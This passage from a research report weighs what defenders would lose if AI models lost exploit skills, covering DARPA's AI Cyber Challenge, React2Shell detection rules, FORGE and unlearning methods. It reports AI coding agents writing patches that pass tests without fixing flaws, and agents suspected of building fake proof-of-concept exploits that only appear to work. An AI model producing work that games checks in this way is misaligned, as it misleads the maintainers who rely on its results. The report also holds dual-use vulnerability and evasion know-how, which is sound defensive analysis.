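CISA avoids the guesswork with its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are using. Defenders can follow it without writing an exploit or asking a model to. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack. EPSS often gives little warning, because its scores are frequently low or missing when a flaw enters the catalogue, according to research that Shaikh cites.

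Shaikh compared these rankings with actual attempts at exploitation. FORGE, the system described in the paper, writes a small web application around the vulnerable package and attacks that, rather than a rebuilt copy of the original product. It triggered 67.8% of 603 flaws, at $1.50 each, and the rate stayed near 68% whether EPSS or CVSS ranked a flaw high or low. The rankings may still be useful, since attackers probably care about other things besides difficulty, such as how many organisations use the software. FORGE also builds each application so that the flaw is reachable, while many real installations are protected because attackers can't reach it.

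A model that writes exploits can sometimes show whether a flaw is exploitable on an organisation's own setup, which EPSS and CISA's list cannot do. If such models become common, the existence of exploit code will also become less useful to EPSS as a signal, because almost every flaw will have some.

### Doing without exploits

Some triage never needed a language model. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs, have been finding crashes for years, and a crash is a PoC for a memory flaw. The curl project runs them continuously. Fuzzers do much less for flaws that break a security rule without disturbing memory. Shakevsky and colleagues give the example of a remote-login program that passed an outsider's text to the computer's login command. By choosing the right text, an attacker could skip the password and become administrator without crashing anything, so a fuzzer would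 miss the flaw. More than 212,000 devices on the internet were exposed.

A model can also reason about the code without running an attack. Anthropic's Mythos model reviewed curl this way in May and checked each finding by rereading the source. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl team confirmed only one, according to daniel.haxx.se. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with almost no false positives.

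This is evidence that a project like curl would lose less from removal than the arithmetic suggests. Reading alone produced accurate reports of bugs, and although the OSS-Scanner findings in November came with reproducers, the service still called 36 ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. PoCs would not have helped with the three documented shortcomings either, because the program did behave that way. Still, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers know it well enough to judge an argument quickly. A small project with one part-time maintainer has more to gain from a test it can run. If models could still find flaws but not prove them, the reports would keep coming and the people receiving them would have to do the proving. A block on reproducing flaws would have the same effect on anyone without an exemption.

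Fixing every reported flaw without first proving it is real would still take work and could introduce new flaws. It would save assessment time, which Stenberg puts at hours to days for a curl report, whereas the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. The team started fixing the ordinary bugs from OSS-Scanner, but eleven were still open about two weeks after the email arrived. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work out the fix by hand. One suggested patch would have created a vulnerability if the team had applied it unread.

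The process is even slower for organisations that only run the software. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for programs on employees' computers took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. With delays like that, even a company that intends to install every patch has to decide which to install first.

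## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: points for proving a flaw

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 to test whether automatic systems could find and repair flaws in open-source software. A contest between machines needs a fixed rule for what counts as a flaw, whereas curl's maintainers can argue over a doubtful report for hours. The organisers chose the proof of vulnerability (PoV) as the standard, and their scoring rules set how many points a proof earned.

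### The 2025 final

Seven of 42 teams reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours. No team could touch its system during that time. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. For *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database of results.

The systems worked on real projects such as curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, across 48 scored challenges. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, but a system could also score with a real, previously unknown flaw.

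A system had 12 hours to search a whole program in some challenges and six hours to examine a proposed change in others. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes chosen data to part of the project. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed four kinds of submission.

| Submission | What the system sends | Most it can earn |
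|---|---|---|
| PoV | Input data that reliably crashes the program through a harness | 2 points |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 6 points |
| Assessment | A verdict, correct or incorrect, on an unproven report of a flaw from the organisers | 1 point |
| Bundle | A claim that a PoV, a patch or a report concern the same flaw | 7 points, with a deduction if the claim is wrong |

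### How the scoring works

PoVs, patches and assessments lose value with time. The guide multiplies their points by a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

The factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For an assessment, time is counted from when the organisers send the report.

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch adds half their combined points, and linking them to one of the organisers' reports adds up to 3 more. If any link is wrong, the team loses the half it would have gained.

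An accuracy factor then applies to the total for each challenge:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were correct. A team keeps nearly all its points at 90% accuracy, 94% of them at 50% accuracy, and only 68% at 25% accuracy.

Under these rules, an immediate patch without a PoV earns 6 points. Adding a PoV for the same flaw doubles the total to 12, because the team gets 2 points for the PoV and 4 for bundling it with the patch.

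Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a program. It submits a PoV after three hours, when the time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch after six hours, when the factor is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The bundle adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The table compares this with what the same system would score if it made mistakes or had no PoV.

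| What the system submits | Points before accuracy | Share right | Accuracy factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoV, patch and bundle, all correct | 9.375 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 9.38 |
| The same, plus five patches that fix nothing | 9.375 | 3 of 8 | 0.847 | 7.94 |
| A correct patch with no PoV | 4.5 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 4.50 |
| The same, plus five patches that fix nothing | 4.5 | 1 of 6 | 0.518 | 2.33 |
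| A correct PoV bundled with a patch that fails | 0.875 | 1 of 3 | 0.802 | 0.70 |

Five bad patches reduce the score of the system with a PoV by about 15% and the score of the system without one by nearly half. Bundling a PoV with a patch that fails is worse still, because the team loses the patch's points, is penalized for the wrong bundle and has two errors counted against its accuracy.

### Why the organisers asked for proof

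A program can grade a PoV by running the input and checking for the crash. It doesn't need an answer key, so it can also confirm real flaws that the organisers didn't know about. To grade an assessment, however, the organisers have to know beforehand whether the report is true.

Requiring proof also penalizes guessing. A PoV that does not crash the program counts against a team's accuracy, but a working duplicate does not. Teams can avoid most penalties by running their PoVs before submitting them. In the final, five of the seven teams had more than 90% of their counted PoVs accepted, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures.

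PoVs helped less with the organisers' reports, of which eight were true and five false. A system that relied on PoVs could confirm a true report but not rule out a false one. Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, mainly used language models to judge the reports and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, respectively. That is respectable for a first sort, but a maintainer who trusted those judgments would have been misled about once in every three or four reports.

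The organisers' remaining reason was that a PoV can test a patch. In the 2024 semifinal, they accepted a patch only if the team had its own PoV for the flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them, so the organisers let teams submit patches without a PoV in the final. They still tested those patches with PoVs, including ones from other teams.

### What a PoV can show about a patch

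In the program that reserves 20 characters for a surname, the registration and settings pages might both use the flawed copying code. One team submits a PoV that sends a long name through the registration page, and a patch that adds a length check there. That PoV no longer crashes the program, so the patch looks right. But another team's PoV, which sends a long name through the settings page, still crashes it.

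The final caught mistakes like this by pooling the PoVs from all seven teams with the organisers' own. A patch had to stop every PoV for the flaw, and the repaired program had to build and pass its functional tests. A patch could therefore stop its own team's PoV and still fail, as lkmidas, a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, points out in *Two-year Recap*. Teams could also try to break each other's patches, which gave those patches a harder test. *AIxCC finals*, which second-placed Trail of Bits published before the results, describes a system that tested PoVs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break a rival's.

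A patch can stop every available PoV without fixing the flaw. Suppose a third team enlarges the space for the surname from 20 characters to 100. If the longest name in any PoV has 90 characters, no PoV will crash the program, but an attacker can still overflow the space with 101 characters. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, describes a patch that stops the PoV as only "likely correct". One of its examples is a patch that wraps a Java program in code that catches every error, which hides the crash but leaves the flaw. DARPA's guide rules out some tricks of this kind, such as fixing a flaw in how a program releases memory by never releasing any.

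Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave two AI coding agents PoVs and crash reports for the planted flaws, and the agents produced 110 patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers read the patches and rejected 46 (42%). Some of the rejected patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the error that made it endless. Another, to an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

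More attempts to break the repaired program should catch more bad patches. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes, in effect looking for a new PoV. All 11 of its counted patches were correct, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the team's strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched may explain part of this result.

### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 distinct planted flaws out of 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. The article refers to "63 challenges", but according to its correction, 63 is the number of planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java, and supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

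DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful PoV, patch, assessment or bundle as a task, and gives total spending of $359,000. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw, since the seven teams often found the same ones.

| Team | Final score | Points from PoVs | Counted patches | Patches correct | Tried patching without a PoV |
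|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 37 | 84% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 24 | 79% | No |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 63 | 32% | Yes |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 60 | 23% | Yes |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 11 | 100% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 4 | 75% | No |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% | Yes |

The ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at proving or repairing flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori showed no activity after the third and fourth phases respectively. Team Atlanta's system kept running and built up most of its lead in the later phases. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The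 system from 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest PoV score, but a bug in the part that submitted patches meant it earned almost no points for repairs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Patching without a PoV

Three systems would submit a patch for a flaw they could not trigger, but only after a wait. Based on interviews with the teams, Trail of Bits says that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a PoV. Team Atlanta's system could also patch without a PoV, but the team switched this off before the final to protect its accuracy.

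In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe how their system tried to patch flaws without a PoV. If half the time had passed without a PoV, a language model read the code that a harness could reach and scored each function for signs of a flaw. The system then asked a model to repair the most suspicious functions. With no PoV to run against the patch, it ran a fuzzer for 60 seconds and accepted the patch if nothing crashed. This is a weak test, because the system had already searched for hours without crashing the unpatched program.

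The three teams that patched without a PoV had the lowest patch accuracy in the contest. Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have come second without them. But the percentages make patching without a PoV look worse than it was. At Theori and Fuzzing Brain, the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues link to faults in the systems, such as poor removal of duplicates. Sheng and colleagues found that a missing parameter in their own system had made the patching programs crash without warning, so the system submitted many patches without running them against PoVs it already had. Their system's 23% accuracy is therefore better evidence of what happens when patches aren't tested than of how well a model repairs a flaw it can't trigger.

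The direct evidence is limited. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches produced without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Of the 85 bundles that paired a patch with a PoV, 79 were correct, compared with one of the three that paired a patch only with the organisers' report.

The systems sometimes patched flaws they had not proved. The organisers had put the same overflow in five places within one function of shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. Three systems patched copies they had no PoV for, some because they recognised the repeated pattern and repaired every copy together. In PDFBox, however, no team patched four of the planted flaws, because none of the systems had triggered them. Most of the systems started work on a patch only once they had a crash, so they usually did not try to fix flaws they could not prove.

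### The 2016 contest asked for more than a crash

DARPA had set a higher standard of proof in an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Automatic systems attacked one another's programs while defending their own. The rules allowed two types of proof.

Both types of proof required more than a crash. A Type 1 proof had to show control of the processor by placing one value in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and another in one of the general registers. The proof and the organisers' software agreed on both values beforehand. Cyber Grand Challenge's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* explains that a Type 2 proof had to read from a private region of memory that the organisers had filled with random secret data. Cyber Grand Challenge's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* sets the amount to be read at four consecutive bytes.

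On the exploitation ladder, a Type 1 proof corresponds to redirecting execution, one step short of running the attacker's code. A Type 2 proof resembles the ExploitBench test that hides a random number in memory, but was easier because the secret was at a known, fixed address. The setting was also much simpler than real software. The organisers supplied purpose-built programs for an artificial system that, according to Team Atlanta, had only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to its operating system).

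The 2016 systems produced these proofs without language models, so that kind of automation would remain available if models lost their exploit skills. However, Team Atlanta found that even the best current program analysis tools needed a lot of extra engineering before they could handle large real programs.

The 2025 contest had a different purpose. According to its guide, the scoring should reward systems for their value to the people who maintain and contribute to open-source projects. In announcing the guide, DARPA (2025) said that patching a flaw counted three times as much as finding one. A crash gives maintainers much of what they need to repair a flaw and check the repair, and they rarely need to see the program taken over.

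### How much exploit skill a crash requires

For most of the planted flaws, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) took little or no exploitation skill. A PoV only has to reach tier 4 on the ladder, which does not include any control over memory, and the harness already provided an entry point.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer without a language model on the same challenges, with 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours per run. It triggered 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug also relied mainly on fuzzing and used models only for supporting tasks such as preparing starting inputs, yet it earned more points for PoVs than every team except the winner.

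Language models helped the contest systems prove flaws that needed harder inputs. The systems proved 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java, and Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to the models. One flaw needed a valid PDF with a particular kind of form inside it. Others needed text that became dangerous only after the program had decoded it. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, the two teams whose systems depended most on models, had the highest PoV scores on Java. Theori (2025) says its system could develop a PoV without any fuzzing. This work takes a close understanding of code and file formats, but some of the models discussed later have that understanding and still can't turn a crash into control of the program.

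The distinction between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it does not hold for some of the Java flaws. Ten of the 23 planted Java flaws were of types such as path traversal, where an input makes the program access a file it should not, or command injection, where an input makes the program run a command. The testing tools report these events as crashes, but the demonstration may already do what an exploit does, as with attacks on web applications.

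A crash also reveals little about how serious a flaw is. Fourteen of the 25 real flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list made a Java program run out of memory or of space for nested function calls. An attacker might use one of these flaws to stop a service, but it offers no obvious way to take over the machine. Only two of the 25 are listed as buffer overflows.

Blocking requests with a classifier could damage systems like these more than narrowly removing the skill from the model would. In their system, Sheng and colleagues told the model that a code change had introduced a vulnerability and asked for a script to create an input that would trigger it. They describe the result as an exploit, although it only had to crash a test program. A classifier that stopped every request to trigger a vulnerability would stop this one, even if the model could do no more than cause a crash. The fuzzer would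 still trigger some vulnerabilities, but the systems would lose many of the Java proofs, which also give them a way to check patches.

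## Detection rules: the React2Shell flaw of December 2025

A detection rule can protect a system whose owner has not yet installed a patch. The rule's writer has to know what the attack looks like, and few people do in the first days after a flaw is disclosed. Researchers, security firms and the affected companies all published accounts of the days after React2Shell became public on 3 December 2025.

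React is a free library for building websites, and the flaw was in React Server Components, which does part of the work on the server. A visitor's browser sends data to the server in a packed form, and React unpacked it without checking it properly. Anyone could therefore run code on the server with a single web request, without logging in. React (2025) published the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, with a severity of 10.0, the highest score on the CVSS scale. One scan found more than 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025).

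### The first three days

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies on temporary protections. The 3 December advisory listed the affected versions but left out the technical details to give people time to patch.

Some companies had defences ready before the public knew about the flaw. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had a rule running on 2 December. The next day, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) renamed the rule to mention the flaw but did not change its logic. Sylvie, who had helped Davidson investigate the flaw, recalls that the two tried their exploit on companies that offered bug bounties, and that filters from Cloudflare and others blocked it. Sylvie also writes that, until the next day, anyone else who had a proof of concept was bound to secrecy.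 This implies that some of the companies told about the flaw in advance had one.

Everyone else had a patch and a short advisory. People soon began posting what they said were proof-of-concept exploits. About 12 hours after the disclosure, Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many were not genuine. Twenty minutes later, Amazon Web Services published a bulletin, *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), with the full text of a rule that customers could install.

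A researcher known as maple3142 published the first working public proof of concept about 30 hours after the disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, that this proof of concept worked. By the next day, Davidson had published one too, Metasploit had a ready-made exploit, and CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using.

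AWS saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of the disclosure, some of them from groups linked to Chinese state interests. But many attackers were using public proof-of-concept exploits that do not work on real systems, so the early attempts did not necessarily succeed. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* reports a surge in attempts between 5 and 8 December, once working exploits were public. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a case in Japan in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period, and one result was a defaced website.

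Cloudflare's rules had matched 582 million requests by 11 December, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. This is not a count of attacks, because the most common senders included a scanner that defenders use to find unpatched servers.

### The outage at Cloudflare

On 5 December Cloudflare broke part of its network while extending this protection. Its filter inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, but Next.js, the most popular of the affected frameworks, accepts up to a megabyte by default. Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, a few servers at a time.

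An internal tool for testing rules could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off. They used a system that changes every server within seconds, and the change triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) says the affected websites, which accounted for 28% of the web traffic it handles, returned errors for about 25 minutes.

The outage resulted from a hurried change to a protective system. No attacker was involved, and the rule had not blocked anything by mistake. A better exploit would not have prevented the outage, although a rule that is right the first time needs fewer urgent changes.

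### What rules built on the invalid PoCs would miss

The invalid PoCs attacked servers that their authors had made vulnerable. According to Wallarm, a security firm, the first one came with a server where somebody had manually registered dangerous functions, such as one for running commands. Real applications don't offer those functions to visitors. Miggo, another security firm, ran a PoC of this type against ordinary Next.js applications and nothing happened. Miggo suspects that AI models wrote many of these PoCs, since a coding agent will sometimes build whatever makes its demonstration appear to work.

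A rule based on such a PoC would match requests that call a dangerous function by name. The real attack happens earlier, while React is unpacking the data, before it checks which function the visitor wants, so the request doesn't have to name a dangerous function, or even one that exists.

The bad rule would still catch some attacks by luck. Trend Micro's list of warning signs includes the names of several functions that run commands, because attackers often use them once they can run code. The rule's owner would see it block attacks and might conclude that it worked, while attackers who used other commands got through.

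Most of the harm researchers documented at the time came from vulnerability scanners. Sylvie saw new scanners that wrongly reported sites as safe. Montel (2025), writing for the security company Patrowl, says tools for monitoring exposed systems also received rushed detections that were often inaccurate. Neither names a firewall company whose rule failed because of an invalid PoC.

A genuine PoC can mislead a rule writer too. Many public PoCs contained a particular JavaScript keyword, and some defenders assumed that blocking it would stop the attack. Trend Micro warns that it does not, because maple3142's shorter exploit never uses the keyword. VulnCheck found that every public exploit it analysed targeted Next.js, although the flaw also affected other frameworks. A rule that fits those exploits might miss an attack on another framework.

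### How to write a rule

The rule writer sets up a vulnerable copy of the software in an isolated laboratory and runs the exploit against it several times. During each run, the writer records the network traffic and what happens on the server, such as which programs start and which files they open.

The rule writer next works out which parts of the request every attack must contain, by changing one part at a time and resending the request. If the attack still works with a different command or a made-up function name, those parts are incidental, and a rule that depends on them will be easy to evade. If the attack fails without some part, that part is a candidate for the rule. A recording of someone else's attack isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a changed request would have worked.

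AWS's rule for React2Shell matches a request only if it meets four conditions. The request must send data to the server and carry a label used for calls to server functions. Its contents must include a status value from React's internal bookkeeping and a symbol that refers to a raw piece of the packed data. A rule with only the first two conditions would block the website's own forms, since Next.js puts the same label on legitimate calls. The other two narrow the rule to requests that look like the attack. The rule also decodes the text in several ways before checking it, so that a simple change of encoding does not hide the attack. AWS still advised customers to test the rule in case it disrupted their sites.

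The next step is to test the rules against variants, which Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes best. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its firewall. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers and paid for 20 distinct techniques. For each one, its engineers reproduced the attack, turned it into a test case, changed the rules and deployed them everywhere. They made 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and the average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes. The test cases now run every time someone changes the firewall.

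Vercel was surprised by how much AI models helped it reproduce the reports, which often depended on details that a person could easily miss. This is the clearest evidence from React2Shell of what rule writers would lose, because reproducing an attack that gets past a firewall is exploit work, and a model without the skill could not do it. Vercel's engineers could have reproduced the attacks by hand, but the company does not say how much longer that would have taken.

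Vercel could also check its rules against real attacks. It added a second protection inside the running application, which blocks the step that turns the attacker's data into code. Each block was logged, and each log entry meant that an attack had got past the firewall. Vercel says these logs show that the firewall was highly effective. The second protection now covers 96% of the platform's traffic, but it may have covered less at first. On 4 December Sylvie found a site hosted by Vercel where the exploit worked once it was past the firewall.

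### False alarms

A rule also has to avoid flagging normal traffic, which is hard when attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% wrongly flags about 100 of the 999,900 harmless requests. If the rule catches every attack, it raises 200 alarms, and half of them are real. If it catches only 60 attacks, perhaps because its author worked from a poor example, it raises 160 alarms, and 37.5% are real.

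| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, if the rule catches all 100 attacks | The same, if it catches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 6% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% | 86% |

With the weaker rule, an analyst wastes more time on false alarms for each real attack caught, but the 40 attacks the rule misses are the bigger problem. If the rule blocks requests instead of raising alarms, each false positive makes a customer's order or login fail.

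The same rule does much better during a surge in attacks. If 10,000 of the million requests are attacks and the rule catches them all, only about 1% of its alarms are false. A rule that seems excellent in the week after a disclosure can therefore become a nuisance months later, when most of the attacks have stopped.

A team needs an exploit, and preferably many variants of it, to measure how many attacks a detection rule catches. It can measure the rule's false-alarm rate without one, using a large sample of normal traffic. If its AI model could no longer develop exploits, the team could still check that the rule doesn't disturb customers, but would find it harder to learn whether the rule stops attacks.

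### FORGE: exploits and rules from one system

FORGE, the system that Shaikh used to compare exploitation with severity rankings, also writes detection rules. Four AI agents research a flaw, build a test application and attack it, and a fifth writes the rules. A separate model grades the attack L0 for no evidence of exploitation, L1 for triggering the flaw, L2 for gaining something significant, such as stolen data, and L3 for full compromise.

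If the attack reaches L1, the last agent reads a record of every web request, command, file access and server response. It then writes rules in two common formats, Snort for network traffic and Sigma for system logs. FORGE produced about two rules for each of 380 flaws.

Shaikh first measured whether the rules were grounded, meaning that their web addresses, commands and file paths appeared word for word in the record. This catches details the model made up. Attacks that stopped at L1 took more turns and left longer records, so Shaikh divided the score by the number of entries. Rules from deeper attacks then scored 0.307 and rules from L1 attacks 0.175, a statistically significant difference.

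This is weak evidence that a rule writer needs more than a PoC. The difference was not significant before the adjustment, and dividing by the number of entries favours the deeper attacks because they left fewer than half as many. A grounded detail can also be useless. For example, the address of a page that exists only in FORGE's own test application would count as grounded, but no attack on a real website would contain it.

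To test for false alarms, Shaikh ran 392 Snort rules on 1,000 artificial harmless requests, and 93.4% of the rules flagged none of them. Rules from L1 attacks did slightly better (95.6%) than rules from deeper attacks (92.9%). Most of the noisy rules were for flaws where the attack looks like a normal request, such as changing a setting without permission.

A thousand harmless requests are too few to show that a rule's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. A rule with a rate of 0.3% would raise no false alarms in such a test about one time in twenty, but it would raise about 3,000 on the website with a million requests. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, a tester would need to send about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

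Shaikh did not test whether the rules catch attacks, which would have required replaying attacks against a working security system. FORGE also leaves out memory flaws in C and C++ programs. But it shows that an AI system can cheaply turn a public description of a flaw into an exploit and a plausible rule. Since at least 2005, researchers have had programs that derive rules from a running exploit, but somebody had to supply the exploit.

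### Rules without an exploit

A rule writer can start from the patch as soon as it is released. The React2Shell patch was about 700 lines long, and Miggo believes the React team deliberately hid the real fix among other changes. Miggo's researchers spent time on a suspicious-looking function that turned out to be irrelevant, and they say researchers at Datadog did the same. AI models made similar mistakes. Even with everyone working from the patch, a working exploit took about 30 hours to become public.

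Models have improved a great deal since then, and one that had lost its exploit skill might still read a patch well. But it could not test its reading by attacking a vulnerable copy, and in December 2025 the untested theories misled people.

A security firm can also capture real attacks by leaving a decoy server on the internet and recording what attackers send to it. This takes no exploit skill, but somebody has to attack first, and the recordings cover only the variants that attackers have used so far. Many of the early React2Shell recordings would also have contained the invalid PoCs. The firm can sort the recordings by checking how the server responded. Elastic's published rule, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) Exploitation Attempt*, looks for attack patterns and also for responses showing that a command succeeded. However, such a response appears only once the attacker is already running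 commands.

Rules can also target what attackers do after they break in, which doesn't prevent the break-in but may help defenders notice it quickly. Trend Micro published searches for cases where Node.js, the program that runs React on a server, starts a command shell or a download tool, which it rarely needs to do. These searches don't depend on the details of the flaw, so they may also catch attacks on flaws that nobody has reported yet. Trend Micro warns that they will probably produce false positives, because some applications do start other programs. They would also miss an attacker who reads passwords from inside Node.js without starting another program.

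Many firewalls already have general rules against injected code. F5, a firewall maker, describes them as a first line of defence that gives defenders time to write a dedicated rule, and admits that nobody can anticipate every variation.

A company without an exploit could combine all of these and be reasonably well protected within a day or two, but it would be exposed in the first hours, when Cloudflare's customers already had a tested rule. Cloudflare had that rule because two people had spent well over a hundred hours on an exploit and Meta and Vercel had warned the large providers in advance. The rule didn't depend on an AI model, so removing the skill from models would do those providers little harm at that stage. Smaller firms that nobody warns would lose more, because a model might be their only quick way to get a genuine PoC.

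### What a published rule gives away

An exploit that helps defenders write detection rules also helps attackers, and the rules themselves can help attackers too. AWS's rule listed four things to look for in an attack, nearly 18 hours before Rapid7 confirmed the first working public PoC. Sylvie believes the rule made the PoC appear considerably sooner, and says several people who worked alongside maple3142 described the rule as a big clue. This account is second-hand but plausible, because the rule pointed to the parts of the patch that mattered. Meanwhile, AWS's customers had gained a protection they could read, test and adapt.

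Once a complete exploit was public, even unskilled attackers could use it. Trend Micro found about 145 public PoCs. Most did not trigger the flaw, but some of the working ones included tools for scanning many sites at once or bypassing firewalls. The surge in attacks began within about a day of the first working PoC's release. Defenders used the same code to check their own servers and correct their detection rules. Cloudflare was still improving its detection a week after the disclosure, in its *WAF Release* (2025) of 10 December.

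Companies can get much of the benefit without publishing anything. Before the disclosure, Meta and Vercel worked privately with the firewall companies, and Vercel later shared the 20 techniques with other hosting providers so they could strengthen their filters. A defender who produces a PoC with an AI model can also keep it private. Attackers then gain nothing from that PoC, though they may be able to ask the same model for their own.

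## Unlearning experiments and the Claude Opus models trained without cyber tasks

Researchers have now tested both ways to remove a skill, unlearning it and leaving it out of training. In recent experiments, they unlearned hacking knowledge from small models and then tested the models with quizzes. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of some Claude Opus models and tested those models on real exploit tasks, so its results are a better guide to what defenders would lose.

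### How unlearning works

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. After each prediction, the training program computes a loss, a number that is low if the model gave the right word a high probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Unlearning uses the same procedure on two collections of text. The forget set holds material the developer wants to erase, such as descriptions of hacking techniques. The retain set holds material the model should still handle well, such as ordinary programming. The basic objective combines them:

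total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The weight λ (lambda) reflects how much the developer cares about keeping the model's other abilities. If λ is zero, nothing protects them, and if it is very large, the model hardly changes.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. If the model gives the right word a probability of p, the ordinary loss is −ln p and the reversed loss is ln p, which has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it further by making the model worse. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a forget loss that levels off at zero. With a one-word answer and the simplest settings, its formula reduces to 2 ln(1 + p).

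| Probability of the word to forget | Reversed loss, ln p | Loss that levels off, 2 ln(1 + p) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 1.28 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 0.19 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.002 |

With the reversed loss, lowering the probability from 10% to 1% reduces the loss by 2.3, and so does lowering it from 1% to 0.1%. With the other loss, the same steps reduce it by 0.17 and 0.02, so protecting the retain set soon offers a larger gain than lowering the probability further.

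The full method, AGT-AO, has two more parts. The first handles conflicts between the loss for forgetting and the loss for keeping, since a change that helps the model forget may damage something it should keep. When the two losses push the weights in directions more than 90 degrees apart, AGT-AO adds a penalty that grows as the directions approach opposite. The second part attacks the model during training. It searches for small changes to the model's internal activity that would bring the forgotten material back, then trains the weights to withstand them. These attacks start only after training has settled, because early attacks can wreck the model's general abilities.

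### Scores on WMDP-cyber

Researchers often measure unlearning of hacking knowledge with WMDP-cyber, the hacking section of a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Li and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. They also ran MMLU, a broad exam that includes questions on computer security, to see what the model had kept.

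| Method | WMDP-cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 44.0% | 58.1% | 65% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 27.3% | 24.7% | 24% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 29.9% | 57.5% | 37% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 28.2% | 57.1% | 45% |
| AGT-AO | 25.3% | 58.3% | 68% |

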